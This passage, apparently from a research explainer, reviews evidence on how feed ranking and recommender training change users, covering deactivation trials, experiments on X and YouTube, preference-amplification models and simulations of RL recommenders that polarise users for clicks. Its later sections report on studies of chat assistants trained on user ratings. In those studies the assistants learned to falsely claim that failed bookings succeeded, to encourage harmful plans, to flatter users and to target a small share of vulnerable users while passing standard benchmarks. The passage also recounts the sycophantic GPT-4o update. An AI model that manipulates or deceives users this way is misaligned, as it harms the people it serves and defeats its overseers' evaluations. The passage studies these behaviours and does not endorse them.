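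People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, with increases on Facebook of about 15% and 69% respectively. On Facebook, uncivil posts became rarer, and posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences became more common. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

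These results don't show whether anyone was better off, because the main outcomes measured were political, rather than mood or satisfaction. The fall in use is also ambiguous, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model visits can get shorter because the posts are worse or because they tempt people less to keep scrolling. The time saved didn't necessarily go to anything better, since Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that people moved to other platforms.

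Participants were randomly assigned, so the change of feed caused the drop in use. But nearly everyone else kept the ranked feed, so the participants' friends and the pages they followed went on posting for an audience that the algorithm would select. If every user had switched, people might have posted different things.

In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from CSMaP, NYU's research centre on social media. But it also cut political news by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news.

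### Paying people to deactivate their accounts

The best experimental evidence on mood comes from trials in which people give up a platform. The largest, from the same partnership, is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first of those weeks, so that everyone took part in a study about deactivating. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

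An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested (p = 0.016), but not after (p = 0.14). Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the gain was equivalent to 3.8% of people switching from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The average psychological intervention in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, between four and seven times the gain from leaving either platform.

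Other trials had similar results. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a trial of 1,095 people in Denmark, in which those who gave up Facebook for a week reported greater life satisfaction than those who carried on as usual. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines a trial during the 2022 French presidential election with earlier ones. The pooled estimate is that deactivating Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. People who left also knew less about the news.

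A small average may hide large effects on a few people. If leaving Instagram improved the mood of one user in ten by 0.4 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average would be 0.04, close to what Allcott and colleagues found. The improvement was largest among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, while on Facebook people over 35 seemed to gain most. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), an earlier experiment by some of the same team, found that people who felt worst beforehand gained most from leaving Facebook. The much larger 2020 trial found no such significant difference.

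Participants also knew the study was about giving up social media, which may have influenced their answers. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. Users who would not give up Facebook for $25 a week never entered the trial, and they may be the ones who benefit most from Facebook or have the strongest habit.

None of this isolates the effect of the ranking, because someone who deactivates Facebook loses their friends' news, their groups and the advertisements as well as the algorithm. Software on some participants' phones showed that leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day and had no clear effect on the total. Much of the time went to apps such as TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by predicted engagement. If engagement ranking makes people unhappy on every platform, a trial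 that moves them from one engagement-ranked feed to another would mostly miss the harm. The small effects therefore can't show that the ranking is harmless or that it caused the harm the trials did find.

The trials also moved people off the platform individually, while their friends stayed. The students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok wanted money to leave by themselves, which suggests that a group could gain much more by leaving together.

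### Trials that change the ranking

Newer experiments change only the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, switched X's ranking on for some users and off for others, mainly to study the effects on politics. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) gave users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, different feeds for eight weeks. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared several alternative rankings on several platforms.

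Switching a ranking like X's on or off still changes both the target and the personalisation. To separate their effects, researchers would have to assign people at random to the four systems in the worked example and ask them some weeks later how they were doing. The two systems based on feeling would be hard to build, because platforms have no good measure of feelings. A platform could start with survey answers and compare a feed that ranks posts by each user's predicted answer with one that ranks them by the average answer.

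## How recommendations change what people want

An audit compares a feed with what its users want when the audit is done. If earlier recommendations helped shape those wants, a close match is weaker evidence that the feed serves users well. However, people use "preference change" for several effects, most of which don't change a person's tastes.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose someone who never used to watch folk music now watches a folk concert every evening. The platform's records would look much the same in each of the cases below.

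| What changed | What happened | If the system stops recommending folk music |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The feed listed more concerts, and the viewer picked from what was there | Viewing falls at once |
| Information | The viewer discovered a kind of music they would always have enjoyed | The viewer can search for more |
| Habits and followed accounts | The viewer subscribed to a folk channel | The channel's concerts keep arriving |
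| Tastes | The viewer came to enjoy concerts that would once have bored them | The enjoyment remains, at least for a while |

Strictly speaking, only a change in taste is a preference shift, because only a change in taste makes a person enjoy the same concert more than they would have before.

A field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them, separated the effect of drawing users' attention to a film from the effect of the information in a recommendation. For each of over 1,000 users, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomly divided the 750 films the site would have recommended most highly into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films from the first group, asked users about films from the second in surveys, and did neither with the third. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the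 third group. Being asked about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation raised it by 1.8 points.

The surveys also asked how good users expected unseen films to be and how sure they were. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to open the film's details page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from information. Exposure may still explain part of the gap between 0.2 and 1.8, because users can notice a film many times in a list of recommendations but see a survey question only occasionally.

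Aridor and colleagues also found signs that watching a film taught people what to expect from similar ones. Someone who enjoys one folk concert has reason to try another, and in the same way, people's film viewing can narrow over time while their tastes stay the same.

### A loop without a plan

Tastes may change too, and a system can amplify the change even if the system is myopic and nobody intends this effect. A user watches what the system shows and comes to like it slightly more. The system updates its predictions to fit the user's new behaviour and shows more of the same, which shifts the user's tastes a little further.

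Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper from Harvard and Facebook, turned this story into a model. As in X's retrieval step, the system represents the user by a vector **u** and each item by a vector **v**, and scores the item z = **u**·**v**. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

so a score of 0 means a 50% chance. The system picks items at random, with a probability proportional to e^(bz). If b is large, it nearly always shows the item with the highest score, and if b is small it shows a wide mixture.

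The user's actual chance of liking the item differs slightly from the prediction:

actual chance = σ(z) + k × m × r(z), where r(z) = 2.33 × z × e^(−z²)

Here k, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced. The factor m keeps the result between 0 and 1, and equals 1 − σ(z) for positive scores and σ(z) for negative ones. The drift function r(z) has the same sign as z, so users like promising items a little more than predicted and unpromising ones a little less. It is largest in magnitude for moderate scores, on the assumption that people with firm opinions are harder to influence.

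After each round, the system updates its picture of the user:

new **u** = **u** + η × average of (actual chance − predicted chance) × **v**

The average is over the items the system might show, weighted by how likely it is to show them, and η sets how fast the system learns. X uses the same procedure to train its model to predict correctly. If the predictions are right, the term in brackets is zero and **u** does not change.

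Kalimeris and colleagues prove that **u** grows longer in every round if three conditions hold. The user must be open to some influence (k above 0). The user must also start with some preference, however slight, because a completely indifferent user (**u** = 0) stays indifferent. Finally, the items must vary in every feature, and no feature can be just a combination of the others. A longer **u** generally means more extreme scores.

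They also claim that every item's score moves further from zero if the features are uncorrelated across items. This is true if each item has a feature to itself, but not in general. The score of an item the user barely likes can fall because the item is unlike those the system shows most. With three items spaced at equal angles in two dimensions, b = 1, k = 0.5 and η = 1, a score can fall from 0.014 to −0.008 in one round.

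### Four steps of the loop

Suppose a feed has two kinds of video, outrage clips and documentaries, each with its own feature. The user slightly likes outrage clips, which have a score of 0.2, and is indifferent to documentaries, so their score stays at 0. Let b = 2, k = 0.5 and η = 4.

In the first round, the system predicts a 55% chance that the user will like an outrage clip, while the actual chance is 65%. Outrage clips make up 60% of the feed, so their score rises by 4 × 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.24. Repeating the calculation gives the other rows.

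| Round | Score of outrage clips | Predicted chance of liking | Actual chance of liking | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 61% | 77% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 71% | 85% | 86% |
| 4 | 1.37 | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.56 | 83% | 85% | 96% |

After four updates, the feed is almost entirely outrage clips, and a user who liked 65% of them now likes 85%. The system only corrected its predictions. No term in the update rewards it for changing the user, though a long-horizon system might have such a term.

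The feed would have narrowed somewhat even if the user's tastes had not changed. If the user's chance of liking an outrage clip had stayed at 65%, the system would have learned this figure and outrage clips would have levelled off at 78% of the feed. The rise from 60% to 78% therefore comes from the system learning the user's existing tastes, and only the rise beyond 78% comes from the change in taste. To separate the two effects, an auditor would have to measure the user's tastes as well as the feed.

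The model's main weakness is its assumption about how users' preferences drift, which is the part that most needs evidence. Kalimeris and colleagues define a user's liking for an item as the system's prediction plus some drift, so liking stays ahead of the prediction however far the prediction has risen. The drift fades for extreme scores but never stops, and it also applies to items the user has never seen. They give no evidence that real people's preferences drift in this way, so the proof is best read as showing what follows if they do.

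To study unwelcome content, they gave some simulated users an initial liking for "problematic" items, which made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. The system became more and more likely to show these items, however rare they were. Users were first drawn to acceptable items that resembled the problematic ones, and this led the system to recommend the problematic items too. The effect was weaker when the system learned more slowly.

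### Facebook's test

Kalimeris and colleagues also tried to interrupt such a loop on Facebook. They selected users if more than a quarter of the videos recommended to them over a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking.

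Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group. Their overall interaction with videos, such as liking and commenting, rose by "up to 2%". Facebook's summary of the research, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the increase as 2%, without the "up to".

The test suggests that Facebook could show these users less borderline content without losing engagement, as measured by interactions. But people may watch such videos for a long time without wanting to like or comment on them publicly, and neither account reports what happened to viewing time. The test also provides little evidence about whether these users' preferences had changed. The ranking may have overestimated their interest from the start, in which case correcting it would help even if nobody's preferences had changed.

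### The experiment on X's feed

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues provides better evidence that a feed changes people. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. X let users choose between the feeds, so the researchers needed no help from the company. About three-quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

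| Difference from users who kept their feed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

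All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. The estimates for switching on are rough because they come from the smaller group. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.7 to 8.7 points for political priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations. The first two rows compare 1,206 users and the third 1,158. The last compares only 556, because the researchers could collect lists of followed accounts for only about half of participants. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with, affective polarisation (warmth towards one's own party and dislike of the other), or well-being.

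Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts users follow. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in those of users who had never switched. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of its earlier influence stayed in their feeds.

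This explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred its lasting influence by comparing different people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently for some other reason, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unrecorded traits might account for some of it.

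The experiment clearly found changes in what people saw and which accounts they followed. The changes in political opinion could come from hearing different claims about current events or from a deeper change in values, and the survey can't separate the two. The results only partly fit the amplification model. The shift to the right occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, who may already have leaned that way. Under that model, Democrats should also have drifted left, but their views hardly changed.

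### Experiments that found little effect

Several other experiments found that changing people's recommendations had little effect on their opinions. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, three months of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram did not significantly change polarisation or other key attitudes.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and so on for up to five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube but altered the mix, so that three of the four were on the same side of the issue as the video just watched for some participants, and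 two of the four for others.

The slanted mix led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Picking at random from the lists would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so exposure alone could explain the change.

Slanted recommendations barely changed people's opinions. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and designed the experiments to detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two significant differences, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

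A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a system radicalises people by showing them increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequence made no detectable difference to their opinions. YouTube's real recommendations on these topics did not become more extreme either, and the most extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones.

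Participants in these experiments watched for about 23 minutes on average. The results are good evidence that an evening of slanted recommendations does not commonly radicalise people, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of months of use, or about the effects on a small group of people who are unusually easy to influence.

### Why the results may be compatible

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they changed different things. The Facebook and Instagram experiment switched off an algorithm people had already been using, and so did the part of the X experiment that found no effect. If an algorithm continues to influence people through the accounts it led them to follow, both should have found little effect. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether also remove the posts from those accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that one such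 experiment, on Facebook in 2018, reduced political polarisation.

The YouTube experiments also changed people's viewing less than their design suggests. Participants made up to four choices each, so a difference of 12 percentage points is about half a video, and 6 points is about a quarter. Moderates who had to start with a conservative video instead of a liberal one ended up slightly more conservative when the later recommendations were slanted. The videos could therefore persuade people, but the algorithm did not change the mix of videos enough to have much effect in one sitting. Over seven weeks on X, people can see many more posts and follow new accounts.

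The YouTube experiments might have missed a shift the size of the one on X, where an index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions in the YouTube experiments had a standard deviation of 0.25, a shift that large would be 0.03 on their scale, near the limit of what they could reliably detect.

Some outcomes also change more easily than others. Most people have long-held party loyalties but may have no settled view of a new criminal investigation. In both the X experiment and the one on Facebook and Instagram, several weeks of a different feed did not measurably change polarisation. But a more targeted change can. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, reports on researchers who used a browser extension to change how much hostile political content people saw on X. Their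 feelings towards the opposing party changed within days. The experiment covered 1,256 US users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. It targeted only hostile posts, whereas switching on X's algorithm changes many kinds of content at once.

Finally, X's algorithm favoured conservative posts for users on both sides, so its effects added up in one direction. On a platform where the ranking pushed each user further towards their own side, shifts to the left and right could cancel out in the average. Researchers would then find an effect only if they measured polarisation or analysed each side separately, as Liu and colleagues did.

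### Users who notice the influence

In the amplification model, users never notice that they are changing. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who do notice and click less as a result. They describe an opinion as a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If the user clicks on a recommendation, the opinion becomes

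c × original opinion + d × latest opinion + (1 − c − d) × recommendation

If the user ignores it, the recommendation drops out, and the opinion becomes

(c × original opinion + d × latest opinion)/(c + d)

Suppose c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, and a platform keeps recommending articles in favour (1) to someone who starts out firmly against (−1). If they click on everything, their opinion moves to 0, then 0.2, then 0.24, and settles at 0.25. If they then stop clicking, it moves to −0.5, then −0.8, then −0.92, and eventually returns to −1.

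The platform's recommendations are a lot to give up entirely just to keep an opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also consider an adaptive user, who cuts back only while their opinion is further from its starting point than they are willing to accept. In the long run, this user's opinion stays within their chosen limit, and they can go on reading some of the articles if these aren't too far from their own view. Whether this is better than clicking on everything depends on how much the user values reading compared with keeping the original opinion.

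Recommendations are harder to resist when they also influence the user's friends. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) replaces the user's own latest opinion in the model with the average opinion of the people around them. Suppose the person in the example stops clicking, but their friends click on everything and have settled at 0.25. The person's opinion then becomes (0.3 × −1 + 0.2 × 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5 and stays there, because the recommendations still influence them through their friends. If both the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's own, the adaptive user's chance of clicking falls towards zero, so they effectively give up the recommendations.

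Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people say they adapt their behaviour to recommendation systems, so it is realistic to assume that users push back. The assumption that users can measure how far their opinions have drifted is less realistic, because someone whose opinion changes slowly may not remember where it began. The models also treat any departure from the original opinion as a loss, even when an accurate article caused it, so they do not distinguish harmful changes from other changes.

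The assumption that opinions return to where they were once a user stops clicking is also doubtful. On X, people who switched the algorithm off for seven weeks showed no clear sign of returning to their earlier views, perhaps because they still followed the same accounts. Those accounts have much the same role as the friends in the later model. A user who wanted to undo the algorithm's influence would probably have to review the accounts they follow as well as change the feed.

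## When a system gains by changing its users

The system in the amplification model gains nothing by moving its users' tastes, whereas a long-horizon system can. The argument that a long-horizon system will steer its users has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system maximises the sum of a user's feedback over a long period.
2. The feedback a user gives depends on their state.
3. The items the system shows affect that state.
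4. Users in some states give more feedback than users in others.
5. Therefore, a good enough optimiser steers users towards the states that yield more feedback, provided that getting them there doesn't cost too much.

A reinforcement-learning program can learn to change its users without anyone intending it and without a theory of persuasion. It only needs experience in which some sequences of items led to higher total feedback.

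The second premise is hard to dispute, and the experiment on X's feed supports the third, at least for opinions about current events. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to accept the fourth. A platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people who are nearly indifferent. The first premise is less certain, since outsiders can't tell how many platforms train their systems this way. It is also unclear whether real optimisers are good enough to find a steering strategy, which is hard when its first steps look like mistakes.

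### A system with two strategies

In an invented example, ordinary content receives 0.5 units of feedback at every step. The system can instead show two items that receive only 0.2 each but turn the user into someone who gives 0.9 at every later step.

| Strategy | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Steering | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 7.6 |

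A myopic system never begins to steer, because steering yields 0.2 at the first step and not steering yields 0.5. Over three steps, steering still yields less (1.3 against 1.5), but a horizon of four steps is enough for it to yield more (2.2 against 2.0).

With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, ordinary content is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and steering is worth 0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.9γ²/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that steering pays when

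0.2(1 − γ²) + 0.9γ² > 0.5

This simplifies to γ² > 3/7, so γ has to be above about 0.65.

Steering can raise a system's expected total even if it fails on most users. If it works on a fraction p of users and leaves the rest at 0.5, the expected total over ten steps is 4.4 + 3.2p. This exceeds the 5.0 expected without steering when p is above about 19%. A system that can predict which users will change gains more, because it can steer only those users.

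The numbers don't measure whether the change is bad for the user. The system's total is the same whether the two weak items are dull lessons that lead to years of enjoying chess or an introduction to online gambling.

In the example, steering also lowers the system's reward at first. If the two items earned 0.6 each instead of 0.2, a myopic system would show them too, and the user would change in the same way. A short horizon therefore prevents only those changes that require the system to accept less reward at first.

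### Incentives that a training method can hide or reveal

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether myopic training reliably prevents a system from making such sacrifices. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise performance, and "hidden" if the learner still acts as though the incentive did not exist. In the example above, the incentive to steer is present whatever the system's horizon, but myopic training should hide it.

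In one of their simplest tests, which involve no users, a program chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one it made in the previous round.

| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects therefore earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating corresponds to steering because it gives up reward now for more reward later, so a myopic program should defect.

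Ordinary myopic programs nearly always defected. Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy was still myopic and the rewards were the same, yet large populations often came to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate did better in later rounds, so they were less likely to be replaced.

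Cooperation also emerged without selection. A single program kept a running estimate of the immediate reward for each action and usually chose the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes chose at random. Because it tended to repeat its last action, the rewards it received were mostly those for cooperating after cooperating (0) and defecting after defecting (−0.5). In three of five runs, it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time.

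Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with simulated users, who became more interested in whatever topic the system put first and used the service more if they liked it. Recommenders trained with the population method became accurate sooner than the others, and they changed both the users' interests and the mix of users faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the population method still caused more change above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, so the finding is only that the training method affects how large those changes are.

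Something similar could happen at a company that chooses its ranking weights by how many people come back. But this is much cruder than the population method, because it selects a few dozen weights instead of copying a whole model. It could favour habit-forming content in general, but it could hardly produce a plan for changing a particular user.

### User tampering in a simulated political feed

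A plan of that kind did emerge in Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They represent recommendation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. A system can have an incentive to influence a user's tastes only if a path of arrows leads from its choice, through those tastes, to its reward. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time generally have such a path.

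They say a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something that the same training would not have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations can't affect tastes. This definition is very broad. A system could meet it by avoiding articles that would make a user more extreme, or by noticing that a user has changed and adjusting its recommendations.

In the simulation, a program recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Whenever the program recommends an article from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which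 exposure to opposing views made some social media users more polarised.

They trained the program by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation. With left-wing users, the program learned a strategy in three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed the user's politics.
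- In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing.
- In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise centrists in the simulation, so it just recommended centrist articles to them. The three phases also appeared with users whose starting tastes differed from any in training.

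The gain from changing users may have been small. Showing a strong left-wing user only left-wing articles would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If the user reached the 75% limit halfway through, the last 15 recommendations would earn 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 clicks, and the first half would add only a few more.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much cruder policy, which recommends sources at random for ten steps and then sticks to the one with the best record, and it earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because the program kept settling on the polarising strategy even though a policy that did not aim to polarise did almost as well. But about a third of the crude policy's random recommendations come from the opposing side, so it also polarises left- and right-wing users before settling on a source. The comparison therefore can't show how well a program would do if it didn't change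 its users.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the idea to simulated systems that designers deliberately reward for influencing users' political beliefs. This is a different danger because the designer chooses which way to push those beliefs. Sparr does not claim that anyone is doing this.

### What is known about real recommenders

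These experiments are all simulations in which the designers decided how users change. They test whether a learning program will find a way to gain by changing users when one exists, but not whether real people change in that way or whether a system would gain by changing them.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences lie along a single line. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed their preferences towards one point, and a myopic recommender did so to a lesser degree. But the researchers wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

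The experiments on real feeds provide only indirect evidence on this question. X's feed changed some users' opinions, but the score X publishes looks myopic, so this is better evidence that recommendations affect people than that a system gains by affecting them. The finding that YouTube's recommendations on two political topics did not become more extreme is some evidence against the idea that its system had learned to radicalise viewers on those topics. However, a system could steer people in many less visible ways.

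A direct test would require a platform's cooperation. The platform could train one ranker to maximise users' next response and another to maximise their responses over several months, then assign users to the two rankers at random. At the end, both groups would rate the same set of new items. If the second ranker had steered its users, their ratings should have moved further than the first group's towards tastes that earn more engagement.

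### Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Developers of chat assistants can also train them on users' feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how this affects a model that has already had safety training. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and simulated its users with other language models. After each batch of conversations, they trained the assistant to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

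| Setting | What the simulated users rate highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful that they want to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Being spared news of an error | To claim that a failed booking succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The conversation after a choice that they enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users take the risk |
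| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Training also made larger models, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, more harmful.

In the first version, every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply. This is most unrealistic for the therapy setting, where many real people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval, and gave these users profiles suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the profiles did not describe these users as gullible.

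Two per cent is enough because the assistant can recognise these users and treat them differently with little effect on its feedback from the rest. Suppose a gameable user gives +1 for encouragement and −1 for caution, and other users do the opposite. Encouragement gets better feedback on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If a phrase appears in the profiles of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others, then 1.8% of all users are gameable and have the phrase (0.02 × 0.9), and 0.98% have the phrase but are not gameable (0.98 × 0.01). A user with the phrase is therefore about 65% likely to be gameable, so the assistant encourages everyone who has it, including the roughly one in three who would have preferred caution.

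Standard tests of the kind developers run before release did not detect the problem. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and toxicity, the assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. These tests contain few if any conversations with the cues that trigger the harmful replies. As in the earlier gambling stream example, averaging across all users hides harm that a system directs at a few of them.

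The targeting result isn't quite steering, because each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply and the assistant gained by exploiting a weakness the user already had. The setting about risky choices is closer, because there the assistant changed what the user did and then benefited from their better mood. But the researchers had arranged for users to enjoy the harmful choice, a setup they call unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which should strengthen any incentive to steer, and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That expectation is reasonable, but their experiments don't confirm it.

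Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, although it improved the benchmark scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering led the assistant to stop falsely claiming success and instead discourage people from taking the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter caught this subtler behaviour much less reliably.

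The researchers also gave a version of the assistant a private space to reason before replying. When it encouraged a harmful plan, the justification in its reasoning was almost always that this was for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. People who read a model's reasoning to detect manipulation may also miss it, since the justifications can sound kind.

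### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

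OpenAI's checks before release also relied on what users seemed to like. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let testers' judgements block a release even when the evaluation and trial results are good.

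The case is good evidence that people's immediate ratings can favour replies that are bad for them. It is not evidence of steering, because flattery can get a thumbs-up without changing the user. OpenAI also did not report that the model targeted vulnerable people. Users in general could see the fault, which is probably part of why the company noticed it within days. An assistant that behaved badly with only 2% of users would be much harder to catch.

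There is some later evidence that sycophantic assistants affect people's states. Ifländer and colleagues cite 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues in which people who talked to such systems became more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts with others. They also cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues of over 391,000 conversations with people who had suffered negative outcomes, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Those users are not typical, and the figure doesn't establish that training on feedback made the chatbots sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' research supports the third premise of the argument for assistants. A test of the fourth would also have to show whether people who feel surer of themselves then rate the assistant more highly or use it more.

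### Shorter horizons

The most obvious way to remove the incentive is to train the system only on the next response. In the two-strategy example, this removes it completely.

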